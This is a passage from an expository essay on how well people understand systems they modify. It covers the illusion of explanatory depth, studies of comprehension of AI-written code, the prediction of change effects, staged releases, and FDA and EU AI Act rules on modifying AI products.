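The usual explanation of the drop is that people discover gaps in their knowledge of a device when they try to explain it. If so, failing to explain a zip should not change anyone's opinion of how well they understand snow. Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, tested this in three preregistered experiments with more than 800 people. Participants rated six things, explained one of them and then re-rated all six. In the second and third experiments, a control group copied out a description of a bedroom instead of explaining anything. The average drops on the seven-point scale were:

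| Experiment | The thing explained | The five other things | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Six devices, such as a zip and a quartz watch | 0.39 | 0.54 | none |
| 2. The same six devices | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| 3. Two devices, two natural phenomena and two economic issues | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.15 |

Participants' ratings of their own understanding fell for things they had not tried to explain. In the table, these ratings seem to fall further than ratings for the thing explained, but Meyers and colleagues warn against drawing that conclusion because the pattern varied from item to item. In the third experiment, people who explained how a speedometer works then rated their understanding of speedometers slightly higher and their understanding of everything else lower.

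Meyers and colleagues suggest that people may have a separate illusion about each thing, and that failing at one explanation may make them feel ignorant in general. Alternatively, people may have been overconfident about everything from the start. An unpublished manuscript by Roeder and Nelson complicates the first interpretation. They found that explaining how to boil an egg, which most people can do, could lower people's ratings of their understanding of other things by a similar amount. However, they had no control group, which matters because the table shows that people in the second experiment who explained nothing lowered their ratings about half as much as those who explained something. Being asked twice must therefore account for part of the usual drop.

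The size of the drop in a person's rating is therefore a poor measure of how little she knew about the device she explained. This does not affect Lawson's evidence of shallow knowledge, which comes from errors rather than changes in ratings.

The ratings also concern only one kind of understanding. In the later experiments, Meyers and colleagues told participants to consider whether they could state how each step causes the next, which means describing a mechanism. Someone who has tried every button on a digital watch could answer many what-if questions about it and still honestly give herself a low rating. These experiments therefore provide less evidence about how well people judge their counterfactual knowledge.

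### Are scientists any better?

Ylikoski, who judges understanding by what people can do rather than how they feel, argues that scientists are prone to the illusion too. They have the same minds as everyone else, and in some ways their situation is harder. Rozenblit and Keil's participants could compare their explanations with an expert's, but scientists at the frontier of research have no expert answer to consult. Journals give detailed rules for presenting data and methods, but none for presenting explanations. Scientists also depend on colleagues in other fields whose understanding they can't test and who have reasons to exaggerate it.

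He suggests several ways the illusion could arise. Scientists may assume they understand whatever has stopped surprising them. After years of learning a difficult theory, they may confuse understanding the theory with understanding the thing it describes. They may also take their confidence that a hypothesis is true as a sign that it explains a lot. Engineers could make similar mistakes with a program that has run without trouble for years, or with a simulator that took months to master.

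Ylikoski calls his suggestions somewhat speculative and presents them as hypotheses for others to test. *Understanding, fast and shallow* mentions studies that found the illusion in experts, which gives his argument some support. Keil (2010), in *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, notes recent views that scientists' understanding may not be so different from lay people's, which is coarse and full of gaps. Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, argues that scientific explanations are always incomplete, but questions whether scientists therefore generally have illusions of understanding. A scientist who treats every explanation as provisional can have large gaps in her knowledge without being under an illusion about them. Heck recommends formal models and preregistration, in which researchers record their plans before they see the results. Both make gaps harder to overlook.

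### Feeling that one understands an AI model

Developers often give users explanations of what a trained model has done, and many studies have judged these explanations by asking users whether they understand. Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, examined how reliable these self-reports are. Their model used seven facts about a loan applicant to predict the risk of default. It was a random forest that combined the votes of 100 simple decision trees.

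The explanations used coloured shading to show how far each fact had moved the prediction up or down from the average risk of 32%. For one applicant, having three or more dependants had lowered it by 7 percentage points. In the online version of the study, 107 people rated their understanding of the model at five stages:

| Stage | Average rating out of 7 |
|---|---|
| After seeing predictions without explanations | 4.33 |
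| After seeing explanations | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the model works | 4.61 |
| After predicting the model's output for new applicants | 4.63 |
| After seeing how many predictions were right | 3.64 |

The participants got an average of 2.66 out of eight predictions right. Random guessing would have averaged 1.86, since six questions had five possible answers and two had three. Another 40 people, who took part with a moderator present, averaged 2.85.

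People who could predict only about a third of the answers rated their understanding above the middle of the scale, and lowered the rating once they saw their results. Everyone who took the test had already seen explanations, so the study can't show whether the explanations improved people's predictions or only made them more confident.

Writing an explanation was a less reliable way to correct people's ratings. It lowered the average rating from 4.60 to 3.95 in the moderated group but made no significant difference online. Online participants spent about seven minutes on it, compared with eleven in the moderated group, so the exercise may only work when people put effort into it.

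Chromik and colleagues suspect that this kind of explanation encourages the illusion because it doesn't show how facts interact. Suppose having dependants lowers the predicted risk only for applicants with a clean credit record. Someone who sees the shading for one of these applicants may expect dependants to lower the risk for an applicant with a bad record too. That expectation would be wrong, even though the explanation was accurate for the first applicant.

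### Scoring an explanation by predictions

A language model's fluent explanation of its answer may be convincing whether or not it describes how the model behaves. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) proposes scoring explanations by *counterfactual simulatability*, which is how well they allow people to predict the model's answers to other questions. A reader sees a question and the model's answer and explanation, then predicts the answer to an altered question or says that she can't infer it from what she has read. The score covers both *generality*, which is how far the explanation applies beyond the original question, and *precision*, which is whether the reader's predictions match the model's actual answers.

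Suppose somebody asks a model whether three retries reduce visible errors at 800 requests a second. The model answers yes, because resending a failed request gives it another chance to succeed. A reader of that explanation would probably predict another yes for 1,100 requests a second. The correct answer is no, because the server is then over capacity. If the model answers no, its explanation has misled her about the model. If it answers yes, her prediction was right even though the model's answer is wrong. Precision therefore measures how well she can predict the model's answers, and she needs other evidence to find out whether those answers are correct.

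The score needs both parts because an explanation can also be precise by implying very little about the model's other answers. "Yes, because the limit is three and demand is 800" might lead to no wrong predictions, but only because the reader can't use it to predict the answer for any other limit or demand.

A high score can overstate how much an explanation helped if readers could have predicted the answers without it. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), people and language models therefore make predictions before and after they see the explanations. If readers were right 80% of the time before and 82% after, the explanations would have added only two percentage points. Such a comparison would have settled the question that Chromik and colleagues left open. But a gain for a language model doesn't show that a person would benefit as much.

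If the altered questions all resemble the original, a reader can score well by repeating the original answer. Even a reader who predicts every answer correctly has been tested only on changes to the input. A developer who plans to retrain the model needs to predict the effect of changing the model itself, which these scores do not measure.

### What a self-rating is worth

Self-ratings are somewhat informative. People who rated their knowledge of bicycles higher made somewhat fewer errors, so an engineer's statement that she doesn't understand a program is some evidence that she doesn't. A high rating is weaker evidence, especially just after she has read an explanation, because the explanation may have raised her confidence more than her ability to predict what the program will do. LeadDev's survey on AI-written code calls for the same caution because it measured respondents' confidence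 that they understood the code, and the share who actually understood it could be higher or lower.

An engineer can easily check her own confidence by writing down a prediction before she runs a test. Suppose she is sure she understands the retry service. To predict the load when demand and the retry limit both rise, she adds their separate effects. In the test, the service makes about twice as many attempts as she predicted, because the two effects interact. If she had looked at the result first, she might have explained it and never noticed that she would have predicted it wrongly.

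## Do people who can foresee the effect of a change modify systems better?

Researchers have rarely tested directly whether people who can foresee the effect of a change, such as a test result, modify systems better, though we might expect that they do. Most experiments measure either what people know about a system or how well they work on it. The few that measure both mostly involve students, small programs and AI models that are now more than a year old.

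### Learning to operate a device

Some older research concerns operating a device rather than changing it. Kieras and Bovair (1983), in *The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device*, found that understanding how a simple device works helps people learn to operate it. *A Simulation Model for Procedure Inference From a Mental Model*, a later report by Kieras, explains why. People who understood the device could work out the exact steps for operating it. Information about the system's overall function or the principles behind it was not important.

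For example, someone who knows that an alarm clock's switch connects the battery to the buzzer can work out that she must turn the switch on before going to bed. She can't work this out from knowing that the clock is meant to wake people, or that quartz crystals vibrate at a steady rate.

Kieras tested this explanation with a computer simulation that inferred the steps from a description of the device. The simulation predicted how long people would pause between actions, on the assumption that they pause longer when they have more to infer. People's response times supported the predictions.

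So a description of the mechanism helped, but only the parts from which people could infer what to do. The other parts can still help someone who wants to modify the device. An operator doesn't need to know that a clock counts a crystal's vibrations, but a repairer who fits a crystal that vibrates twice as fast needs to know this to foresee that the clock will run at double speed.

### Building a game with a coding agent

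In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 computer science students to build a web-based variant of noughts and crosses on a five-by-five board. A randomly chosen half had a coding agent that edited their files directly. The others had a chatbot that couldn't see their code and gave only generic snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Both tools used OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The agent users finished sooner and met more of the requirements.

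The students then answered 12 questions about their own code, seeing only the snippets that the questions included:

| Question | Agent users | Chatbot users | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of these names appear in your code? | 70% | 79% | 0.035 |
| Which of these two equivalent snippets is yours? | 59% | 96% | below 0.001 |
| What is this piece of code for? | 63% | 86% | 0.004 |
| What would happen if this piece of code changed? | 74% | 75% | 0.92 |

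Agent users did worse on every type of question except those about the effect of a change. Each student got three questions of that type. One asked what would happen if somebody renamed the part of the page that shows whose turn it is but left the old name in the rest of the code (the message would never update). Another was about removing the rule that centres the page, and the third was about a loop that skips the last row of the board.

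Balepur and colleagues suggest that these questions may have been too easy, or that agent users still understood how the website behaved, though not its code. Both groups got about a quarter of the questions wrong, which gives little support to the first explanation. Students may instead have relied on general knowledge, since anyone who knows what a centring rule does can say what happens without it. But the questions about purpose also showed the relevant code, and agent users did much worse on those.

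The study could also have missed a real difference. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published standard errors, runs from about 18 percentage points worse for the agent users to 16 points better. A deficit as large as the 23 points on the purpose questions is therefore unlikely, but a deficit of ten points is still possible.

### Extending the game

Next, the students had 20 minutes to extend their games. They had to let a player win by occupying all four corners, colour the two players' symbols red and blue, and add a reset button. Everyone now used the chatbot, so the agent users had to work on code that the agent had mostly written. Only 16% of students said they had expected this task.

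In the researchers' statistical model, the agent users met about 4 percentage points more of the criteria, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.71). The difference was small in the model because two effects roughly cancelled out. The agent users' better starting code raised their score by about 18 points, but their weaker comprehension lowered it by about 20.

This is the best evidence in these studies that understanding a program helps people change it. It is not conclusive, because the researchers didn't control how well each student understood the code. A careful student may both answer questions well and extend the game well without one causing the other. The model adjusts for scores on a quiz about web programming, but that covers only some of the ways students differ.

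The result is also weak evidence about foresight in particular, because the model combines all the questions into one comprehension score. The two groups did equally well on the questions about changes, so the 20 points must come mainly from the agent users' poorer answers about what their code contained and what it was for. Within each group, the students who could foresee the effects of changes may still have extended their games best. Balepur and colleagues have released their data, so somebody could check this, although three questions per student would give only a rough answer.

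Knowing what the code contains could help a student modify it. To add the four-corner rule, for example, a student first has to find the function that checks for a winner. One agent user said that comments in the code showed where to add new features, but that not having fully reviewed the code made it much harder to understand everything.

### Adding a feature to someone else's program

Engineers often have to change programs they did not help build. Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025) gave 15 graduate students about 3,800 lines of an unfamiliar sports application. The students had 30 minutes to add one feature without AI, then 30 minutes to add another with GitHub Copilot, an AI programming assistant. With Copilot, they finished the first part of the task in half the time and passed an average of 7.2 out of 13 tests, compared with 4.2 without it.

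After each feature, the students answered eight questions about the program. They scored 52% without Copilot and 48% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.59). Everyone used Copilot second, when they already knew the program better. That could have hidden some harm caused by Copilot, though tiredness could have had the opposite effect.

Two of the eight questions asked how the application would behave if somebody removed a particular block of code. Scores on these fell from 57% to 50%, a drop that could again be due to chance. The students whose performance improved most with Copilot tended to have the largest drops on these questions (a correlation of −0.57, p = 0.026). But Qiao and colleagues tested five categories of question. If there were no real correlation in any category, at least one of five independent tests would still give a p-value that low about 12%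 of the time. After a stricter correction, the p-value was 0.30.

Two students' results are more informative than this correlation. One student passed all 13 tests by pasting in Copilot's first solution, but scored 5 out of 15 for comprehension. Another passed nine tests but got no marks on the questions about removing code. So a person can make a successful change without being able to foresee the effects of other changes, at least when an assistant writes the code and the task comes with clear requirements. The tests covered only the new feature, though, so they wouldn't necessarily have revealed damage elsewhere in the application.

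Students who understood the program better also worked differently. With Copilot, the eight highest scorers went from writing code back to looking at it an average of 10.8 times, compared with 2.3 times for the other seven. The top eight spent 8% of their time reading Copilot's responses, while the other seven spent 24%. Similarly, Balepur and colleagues found that agent users who accepted edits one file at a time averaged 78% on the comprehension questions, while those who let edits through by simply sending another prompt averaged 62%. In both studies, the careful students may just have been better programmers. The agent users who accepted edits one file at a time had also done better on the quiz before they started.

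### Finding planted faults

Another way to test whether people understand a program is to plant faults in it and see whether they notice. Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, did this with 35 students, academics and professional developers. Each participant wrote one short piece of Java code by hand, produced another with an AI chat, and only read the description of a third task. The experimenter then planted four faults in each piece the participant had produced and five in a ready-made solution to the third task. Typical faults were a plus changed to a minus or a number off by one.

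| Code | Faults found | Average time per fault | Estimated time per fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-written | 88.5% | 37.1 seconds | 32.5 seconds |
| Written with AI | 80% | 60.4 seconds | 41.6 seconds |
| Not seen before | 66.9% | 108.5 seconds | 87.2 seconds |

The estimates in the last column adjust for differences between people and tasks, and are less affected by a few very slow searches. By these estimates, participants took 28% longer per fault in AI-assisted code than in their own (p = 0.043), but less than half as long as in code they hadn't seen. They therefore learnt something about the code by producing it with AI. They learnt less if they used more of the AI's code unchanged or pasted more of the task description into their prompts.

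Using the AI saved participants time overall. They took about 14 and a half minutes to produce code with it and nearly 25 minutes without it. They then spent about 30 seconds longer looking for faults in the AI-assisted code, and missed more of them. But each task involved only a single method, a small unit of a program. An engineer might lose much more time searching a large program that she doesn't understand.

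Participants couldn't run the code while they searched for faults, so they often had to work out what a line would do. This resembles answering a what-if question in reverse, because they saw code that somebody had already changed and had to notice that it no longer matched the description. But they could also find a fault by remembering the original code. They said they had done so for 59% of the faults they found in their own code and 34% of those in AI-assisted code. Someone who remembers that a line had a plus in it can spot a minus without knowing what difference it makes. The advantage of self-written code may therefore come partly from memory rather than foresight.

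### Working without the AI

*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) describes an experiment by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin in which 52 software developers had to learn an unfamiliar programming library, a collection of ready-made code. Some were randomly assigned AI help. They scored 17% lower on a later test without it (p = 0.010) and did not finish the task significantly faster. Qiao and colleagues report that the gap was largest on questions about debugging, which is more like modifying a program than recalling a function's name is.

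Shen and Tamkin assigned the AI at random, so we can conclude that using it lowered the average score. Developers who delegated the work to the AI scored lowest, but they chose to delegate, so other differences between them and the rest could explain their scores. The test also measured knowledge of a library that developers can use in many programs, not knowledge of one program they had to change.

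A smaller experiment by Tarek Alakmeh and colleagues (2026) found no such gap. They asked 21 developers to modify an unfamiliar web application, and those with AI understood it about as well as those without. But Oertel and colleagues report that results differed between types of user. Developers who let the AI steer them did well only while they had access to it, and struggled to answer comprehension questions and to apply what they had learnt to new tasks.

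### Do people know when they don't understand AI-written code?

People overestimate how well they understand everyday devices, but programmers' ratings of their own recent code were fairly informative. In the experiment by Balepur and colleagues, students' ratings of their understanding accounted for about a third of the variation in their comprehension scores. Their ratings of how easily they could extend their code accounted for about a fifth of the variation in how well they did so. Both links were stronger than the one Lawson found between people's ratings and their errors about bicycles. However, the figures for code combine both groups of students. Agent users could have rated themselves lower simply because they knew the agent had done most of the work. Since they would also tend to score lower, ratings would correlate with scores even if none of them could judge their understanding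 more precisely.

Before participants in the fault-finding experiment knew they would have to search their code for faults, they rated how well they understood each piece they had produced. Each extra point on the five-point scale was associated with about 20% less time per fault. However, of the 33 participants who gave ratings, 18 rated their own code and the AI-assisted code the same, 12 rated their own code higher, and three rated it lower.

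Professional engineers can also finish a task knowing little about the code. In *I'm Not Reading All of That* (Catalan, Monderin and colleagues, 2026), four engineers used a coding agent to write a script that copied data between spreadsheets. Afterwards, none could say how many functions the script had, and only two could explain what the first function did. Engineers rarely need to know the number of functions, but they may well need to know what a function does before they change it. We can't tell from four people how common this is.

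### What a direct test would look like

The studies of AI-written code differ in what they asked people and in whether those people went on to change the same program:

| Study | Participants | Questions about the effect of changing code | Later change to the same program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balepur and colleagues | 54 students | 3 of 12 | Yes |
| Qiao and colleagues | 15 graduate students | 2 of 8, after each feature | Yes, after the first set of questions |
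| Oertel and colleagues | 35 students, academics and developers | None | No |
| Catalan and colleagues | 4 engineers | None | No |

In the two studies with questions about the effects of changes, the researchers could have compared each person's answers with the quality of their next modification, but they did not. Balepur and colleagues related extension scores to the combined comprehension score. Qiao and colleagues looked at whether people who gained more from Copilot also gained or lost comprehension, but not at whether good answers after the first feature led to better work on the second.

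Oertel and colleagues cite a 1987 study by Littman and colleagues for the claim that incomplete understanding makes modifications error-prone. That is plausible, but understanding can be incomplete in several ways. An engineer may not know where the retry limit is set, what the timer is for, or what will happen to the load if she raises the limit. Each gap could lead to a different mistake. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), a proposed method for studying programmers who use AI, scores their understanding of the process separately from their understanding of the solution, based on explanations they give after a task. But explaining a solution is different from predicting what a change to it would do.

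A direct test would start with engineers who had never seen the program. Half of them, chosen at random, would spend an hour predicting the effects of small changes to the retry service and running each change to check their predictions. The others would spend the hour studying an accurate description of the loop, the timer and the queue. Everyone would then make a change that neither group had practised, such as having the service wait longer before each retry. The experimenters would check whether the change worked and whether it broke anything else, including when the database was slow. If the engineers who practised predicting broke less, that would be good evidence that foresight helps. The experimenters would also need to ask both groups a separate set of what-if questions just before the modification, because the engineers who studied the description might answer them equally well.

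## What must be known to change a system safely?

The experiments so far don't settle whether people who can foresee the effects of changes modify systems better. But there is an argument that safe modification depends on such foresight:

1. To modify a system is to intervene on it.
2. A modification is safe to make only if somebody has foreseen its effects on the things that matter, or has limited how bad those effects can be.
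3. To foresee the effects of an intervention is to answer what-if questions correctly.
4. So a description of the system's mechanism makes a modification safer only through the what-if answers that people can get from it.

The first premise needs a small qualification. If editing the retry limit also forces a restart, the edit intervenes on more than the limit. It is still an intervention on the service, and the engineer can ask what the edit and the restart would do together.

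The second premise is about what somebody knew before the change, not how things turned out. By that standard, Knight Capital's programmers made an unsafe change in 2005 when they moved Power Peg's counter without retesting the code, even though nothing went wrong for seven years. The premise does allow someone to make a change without knowing all its effects, provided they know the damage is limited. An electrician can fit a fuse without foreseeing which appliance will fail, as long as she knows that the fuse would blow if the current rose too high. That knowledge is also an answer to a what-if question.

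### Changing a setting and changing the structure

An engineer changes a *setting* when she gives an existing variable a new value, such as a retry limit of two. She changes the *structure* when she adds or removes parts, or changes how one variable depends on others. One objection to the argument is that a structural change can remove the dependences her answers relied on.

Suppose she replaces the retry limit with a queue. Failed requests join the queue, and the service resends them in order of arrival, no faster than the server can handle, until they succeed. The operator who memorised what happens at each retry limit can no longer predict how the service will behave, because the limit no longer affects it.

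An engineer who knows how the parts behave can still work out what will happen. On an ordinary day, the service makes 808 attempts a second, as before, and users see no errors. At 1,100 requests a second, only 990 succeed, so the line grows by 110 requests a second. After ten minutes it holds 66,000, and a new request waits about 67 seconds instead of returning an error.

She is still answering what-if questions, but about the parts, such as how many attempts the server can complete in a second. She also assumes modularity, meaning that the server will behave as before when something new feeds it. The argument therefore holds for structural changes, but they require more knowledge. To change a setting, she may only need to know how the outcome depends on it over the relevant range, but to change the structure, she needs to know what each part depends on and how the parts fit together. Woodward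 holds that a good description of a mechanism contains this information, so here the two kinds of knowledge are largely the same.

Retraining a model is harder to fit into this scheme because it can alter all the network's numbers at once, so a developer has no guarantee that any part will behave as before. The developers who fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code could not have predicted the result from a list of unchanged parts. When modularity fails like this, people have to try the change on a copy and test the result.

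### Questions that nobody asks

People ask what-if questions only about variables they have thought of. CERRE, a European research centre whose members include Apple and Microsoft, gives a hospital example of this danger in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026).

In the example, one AI system estimates each patient's risk before surgery. On the ward, a system from another supplier monitors patients for signs that they are getting worse, and it uses the first system's estimate to set its alarm threshold. The first supplier then retrains its model on more recent patients, which makes it more accurate for the elderly. The ward system may now perform worse, although nobody has changed it.

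Suppose, for example, that the ward system is slower to alert nurses about patients whose estimated risk is below 10%. If the old model put a patient at 12% and the new one puts her at 8%, nurses will be alerted about her later than before. The first supplier could answer every question about its own model correctly and never think to ask about alerts. Seeing a diagram of how the hospital's systems connect would prompt the supplier to ask.

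The argument's conclusion is too narrow, because a description of a mechanism can also help by suggesting questions, although the patient is no safer until somebody answers them. A description can leave out the variable that matters, as the wiring diagram of Thompson's evolved circuit did.

Having a complete description of a system doesn't guarantee that someone can predict the effects of changing it, either. Code reviewers can read all the code involved in a change, but *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that they struggle to predict side effects on distant parts of a program, though they easily spot local errors. One of its examples is a new default for a timer, which looks like a minor edit but can affect many parts of the program.

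### Values that nobody has tested

Another objection is that people who know the mechanism can predict what will happen beyond the values they have tested. For example, an engineer who knows the retry service's capacity can predict the jump in attempts when demand exceeds it, but an operator who has only tested lower demand can't.

That is true, but the engineer's next change is safer because of her prediction, which answers a what-if question. Her case is therefore an example of the argument's conclusion, not an exception to it.

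Predictions from a mechanism are also uncertain under new conditions, because a factor that made no difference before may start to matter. Puckett's theory of triangular wings, for example, misled designers because it omitted friction. An engineer who extrapolates needs some reason to think her description includes everything that will matter under the new conditions.

### Effects that somebody minds

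Someone could foresee every effect of a change and still not know which ones were harmful. Suppose each request to the retry service charges a customer's card. If the first attempt succeeds but the reply gets lost, the service tries again and charges the customer twice. The same extra attempt would be harmless if the request only looked something up. An engineer therefore can't judge whether extra attempts are harmful just from knowing how many the service makes.

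This means that counterfactual knowledge is not sufficient for safety, even when combined with a description of the mechanism. The engineer also has to learn what matters from the people who use the system, or from whoever is responsible for it. This limit does not refute the argument, since the second premise already refers to "the things that matter".

### Releasing a change in stages

Engineers often limit the damage a change can do instead of predicting it. In a *staged release*, they give the new version to a small share of users and watch for trouble. If they find any, they restore the old version, which they call a *rollback*. This can limit the harm from a bad change to, for example, 1% of users for an hour.

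That works only if the harm shows up while few people have the new version. Suppose an engineer raises the retry limit from three to ten for 1% of requests during an overload of 1,100 requests a second. The load would rise by only about seven attempts a second, from 2,262 to 2,269, and she would probably not notice. If she then raised the limit for all requests, the load would more than double, to about 5,240. The extra attempts do little damage until there are enough of them to make other attempts fail.

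Rare faults are also hard to see in a small trial. The coding agent that misread its instructions wrote a loop with three attempts instead of four. In a trial with 1% of the traffic, or eight requests a second, users would see an error about every 35 hours. An engineer who watched for a day would have an even chance of seeing none. After the full release, users would see an error every 21 minutes.

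Finally, people must be able to undo any harm the change causes. Restoring the old program does not refund a customer, recall an e-mail or recover a deleted file. At Knight Capital, going back to the previous version made things worse.

Staged release therefore reduces how much an engineer must foresee, but she still has to answer some what-if questions. She needs to know whether her monitoring would detect the harm, whether the effects on the small group of users would match the effects on the rest, and whether a rollback would restore the old behaviour. In the hospital example, the supplier might monitor its own model's accuracy, see it improve, and extend the update to every hospital.

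### Relying on an AI to understand the code

An engineer could also rely on an AI to foresee a change's effects. In *Code Understanding Is a Bottleneck for Coding Agents*, Balepur, Tomlinson and Schnabel (2026) tested how well agents perform as a task grows. They generated 6,840 small programming tasks, such as removing unused functions or passing a new value through a chain of functions. Each task came in six sizes, from 5 to 200 of whatever made it harder, such as functions to edit.

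Language models that could only read and write text did worse as the tasks grew. Agents that could also run programs usually stayed close to perfect, because they wrote scripts to do the searching and editing. The main exception was tasks with a long list of instructions to follow at once.

The researchers then devised a task that was harder to automate. They gave each agent two blocks of code that did nearly the same thing, and the agent had to move everything the blocks shared into a common block, leaving only the real differences. Shared code could look different in the two blocks because the researchers had renamed variables, reordered lines or split one calculation into several. Accuracy fell as the blocks grew from 5 lines to 200. It improved most when the researchers stopped renaming variables, which suggests that the agents relied partly on names to judge what code did.

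These failures were mostly not dangerous, because the agents preserved the code's behaviour in more than 90% of cases. They usually failed by leaving too many lines unmerged. So the experiment shows a limit on how well agents recognise equivalent code, not that they break large programs. Balepur and colleagues also examined agents' attempts at real software problems. The more often an agent had to read and analyse code, the more likely it was to fail. This predicted failure slightly better than the number of edited lines did, but both correlations were weak (−0.20 and −0.16).

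### Asking an AI what a change will do

Predicting the effect of a change is a more direct test. Plein, Zidane and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Change Prediction*, made many small random changes to Python programs and recorded how each change affected the output. They then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the results. Given a new change of this kind, the model predicted the output correctly 95% of the time. Given a desired output, it found the exact change needed 71.6% of the time. Current language models without this training scored between 10% and 33% across the tasks.

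This is Durand's method applied to code, with a trained model in place of his charts. Like his propeller tests, it needs no theory of how the system works, so it supports the view that people can get what-if answers without a description of the mechanism. But the changes were the kind a mutation tool makes, and a programmer's edits are often larger. Plein and colleagues point out that anyone can check a prediction by running the changed program, though an engineer who can do that easily and safely has little need for the prediction.

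An engineer has more need to predict the effects of a change when changing one program might break others that depend on it, because running every test after every edit takes too long. *Software World Models* (2026) describes a language model that learns from trial changes which components a given edit will break. On artificial systems it had not seen, the model scored 0.571 on a scale where 1 is perfect. A simpler method, which lists every component the edit could reach, scored 0.431. The score combines the share of predicted failures that happen with the share of actual failures that were predicted. If the model's two shares were equal, it would miss about 43% of the components that break.

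Other researchers use "impact" in a narrower sense. In one task in *Agent Retrieval Bench* (2026), an agent sees an edit and has to find the other files it affects, and the answer key is based on the other files that developers changed along with it. *Hybrid Source Code Change Impact Analysis* (2026) similarly counts code as affected if somebody has to create or modify it as a result. Raising the retry limit to ten may require no other edit and still overload the database, so an agent could get a perfect score on such a task without being able to warn anyone about the overload.

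An engineer who relies on an AI's predictions can do without some knowledge of the program, but she needs to know how far to trust the AI. If the AI was right about 95% of small random changes, that is little evidence that it will be right about adding a queue. She needs to know how accurate it has been on changes like the one she is planning, and she still has to decide which effects to ask about.

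### What American regulators ask for

Regulators face the same problem with AI products that change after they go on sale. In the United States, a manufacturer must normally apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again before making a significant change to a medical device. Under FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the manufacturer can instead ask the agency to approve a plan listing future changes along with the device. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) explains that the approval covers those changes only if the manufacturer makes them exactly as the plan prescribes.

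The plan has three parts: a description of the changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an impact assessment. The December 2024 version of the guidance, which the company Innolitics has posted online, explains what the assessment should contain. The manufacturer should:

1. compare the device with each change made separately to the device with none;
2. discuss the benefits and risks of each change;
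3. discuss how the planned tests will keep the device safe and effective;
4. discuss how making one change affects another;
5. describe the combined effect of all the changes.

Most of these are what-if questions. The last two concern interactions between changes. Even three optional changes allow eight versions of the device, and the FDA recommends that a plan include only a limited number of specific changes.

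The manufacturer should also compare each new version with both the original device and the last version. Suppose each update is allowed to miss one more cancer in 100 than the version before it. Five updates in a row could pass that test, yet the fifth could miss five more in 100 than the original, which only a comparison with the original would reveal.

In a 2025 webinar, FDA staff gave the example of a system that highlights possible cancers in images taken with the help of a drug. The plan lets the manufacturer retrain the model to work faster, as long as its accuracy stays above set levels. An update that makes it 20% faster and is otherwise equivalent needs no new application. Using the system with a different dose of the drug is not in the plan and could affect safety, so the manufacturer has to apply again.

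The FDA also asks for some knowledge of the mechanism and of the designers' reasons. Manufacturers should describe the model and justify each change to its architecture, such as a different number of layers. Even a justified update is not released if it fails its preset tests and the manufacturer can't trace the failure to something outside the plan.

### What the European Union asks for

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. These requirements will apply from late 2027 or 2028. The provider must assess whether the system meets them, and assess it again after a "substantial modification". According to CERRE, this is a change that the original assessment did not foresee or plan, and that either affects whether the system meets the requirements or alters its intended purpose. Under *Recital 128* of the Act, a system may keep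 learning after its release if the provider determined and assessed the resulting changes in advance.

The EU therefore also asks mainly for counterfactual knowledge. To decide whether a change is substantial, the provider has to know how it would affect accuracy, robustness and similar properties. Neither the EU's rules nor the FDA's depend on whether the change is to a setting or to the system's structure. An FDA plan can include adding layers to a neural network. In one of CERRE's examples, an employer's change might count as substantial even though it only lowers the score applicants need to be shortlisted. In June 2026, the Commission was still writing guidelines on which changes count as substantial.

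CERRE also describes the EU's general guide to product rules, under which a manufacturer need not repeat tests on aspects that a modification leaves unaffected. This saves work, but someone has to know which aspects are unaffected. In the hospital example, the supplier planned its update in advance, so the update would probably not count as substantial when judged on its own, even if the ward's alarms got worse. The FDA's questions address this problem more directly, because under them manufacturers should consider whether they need to test a device together with other equipment that uses its output. A supplier can do that only if it knows what each hospital has connected to the device.
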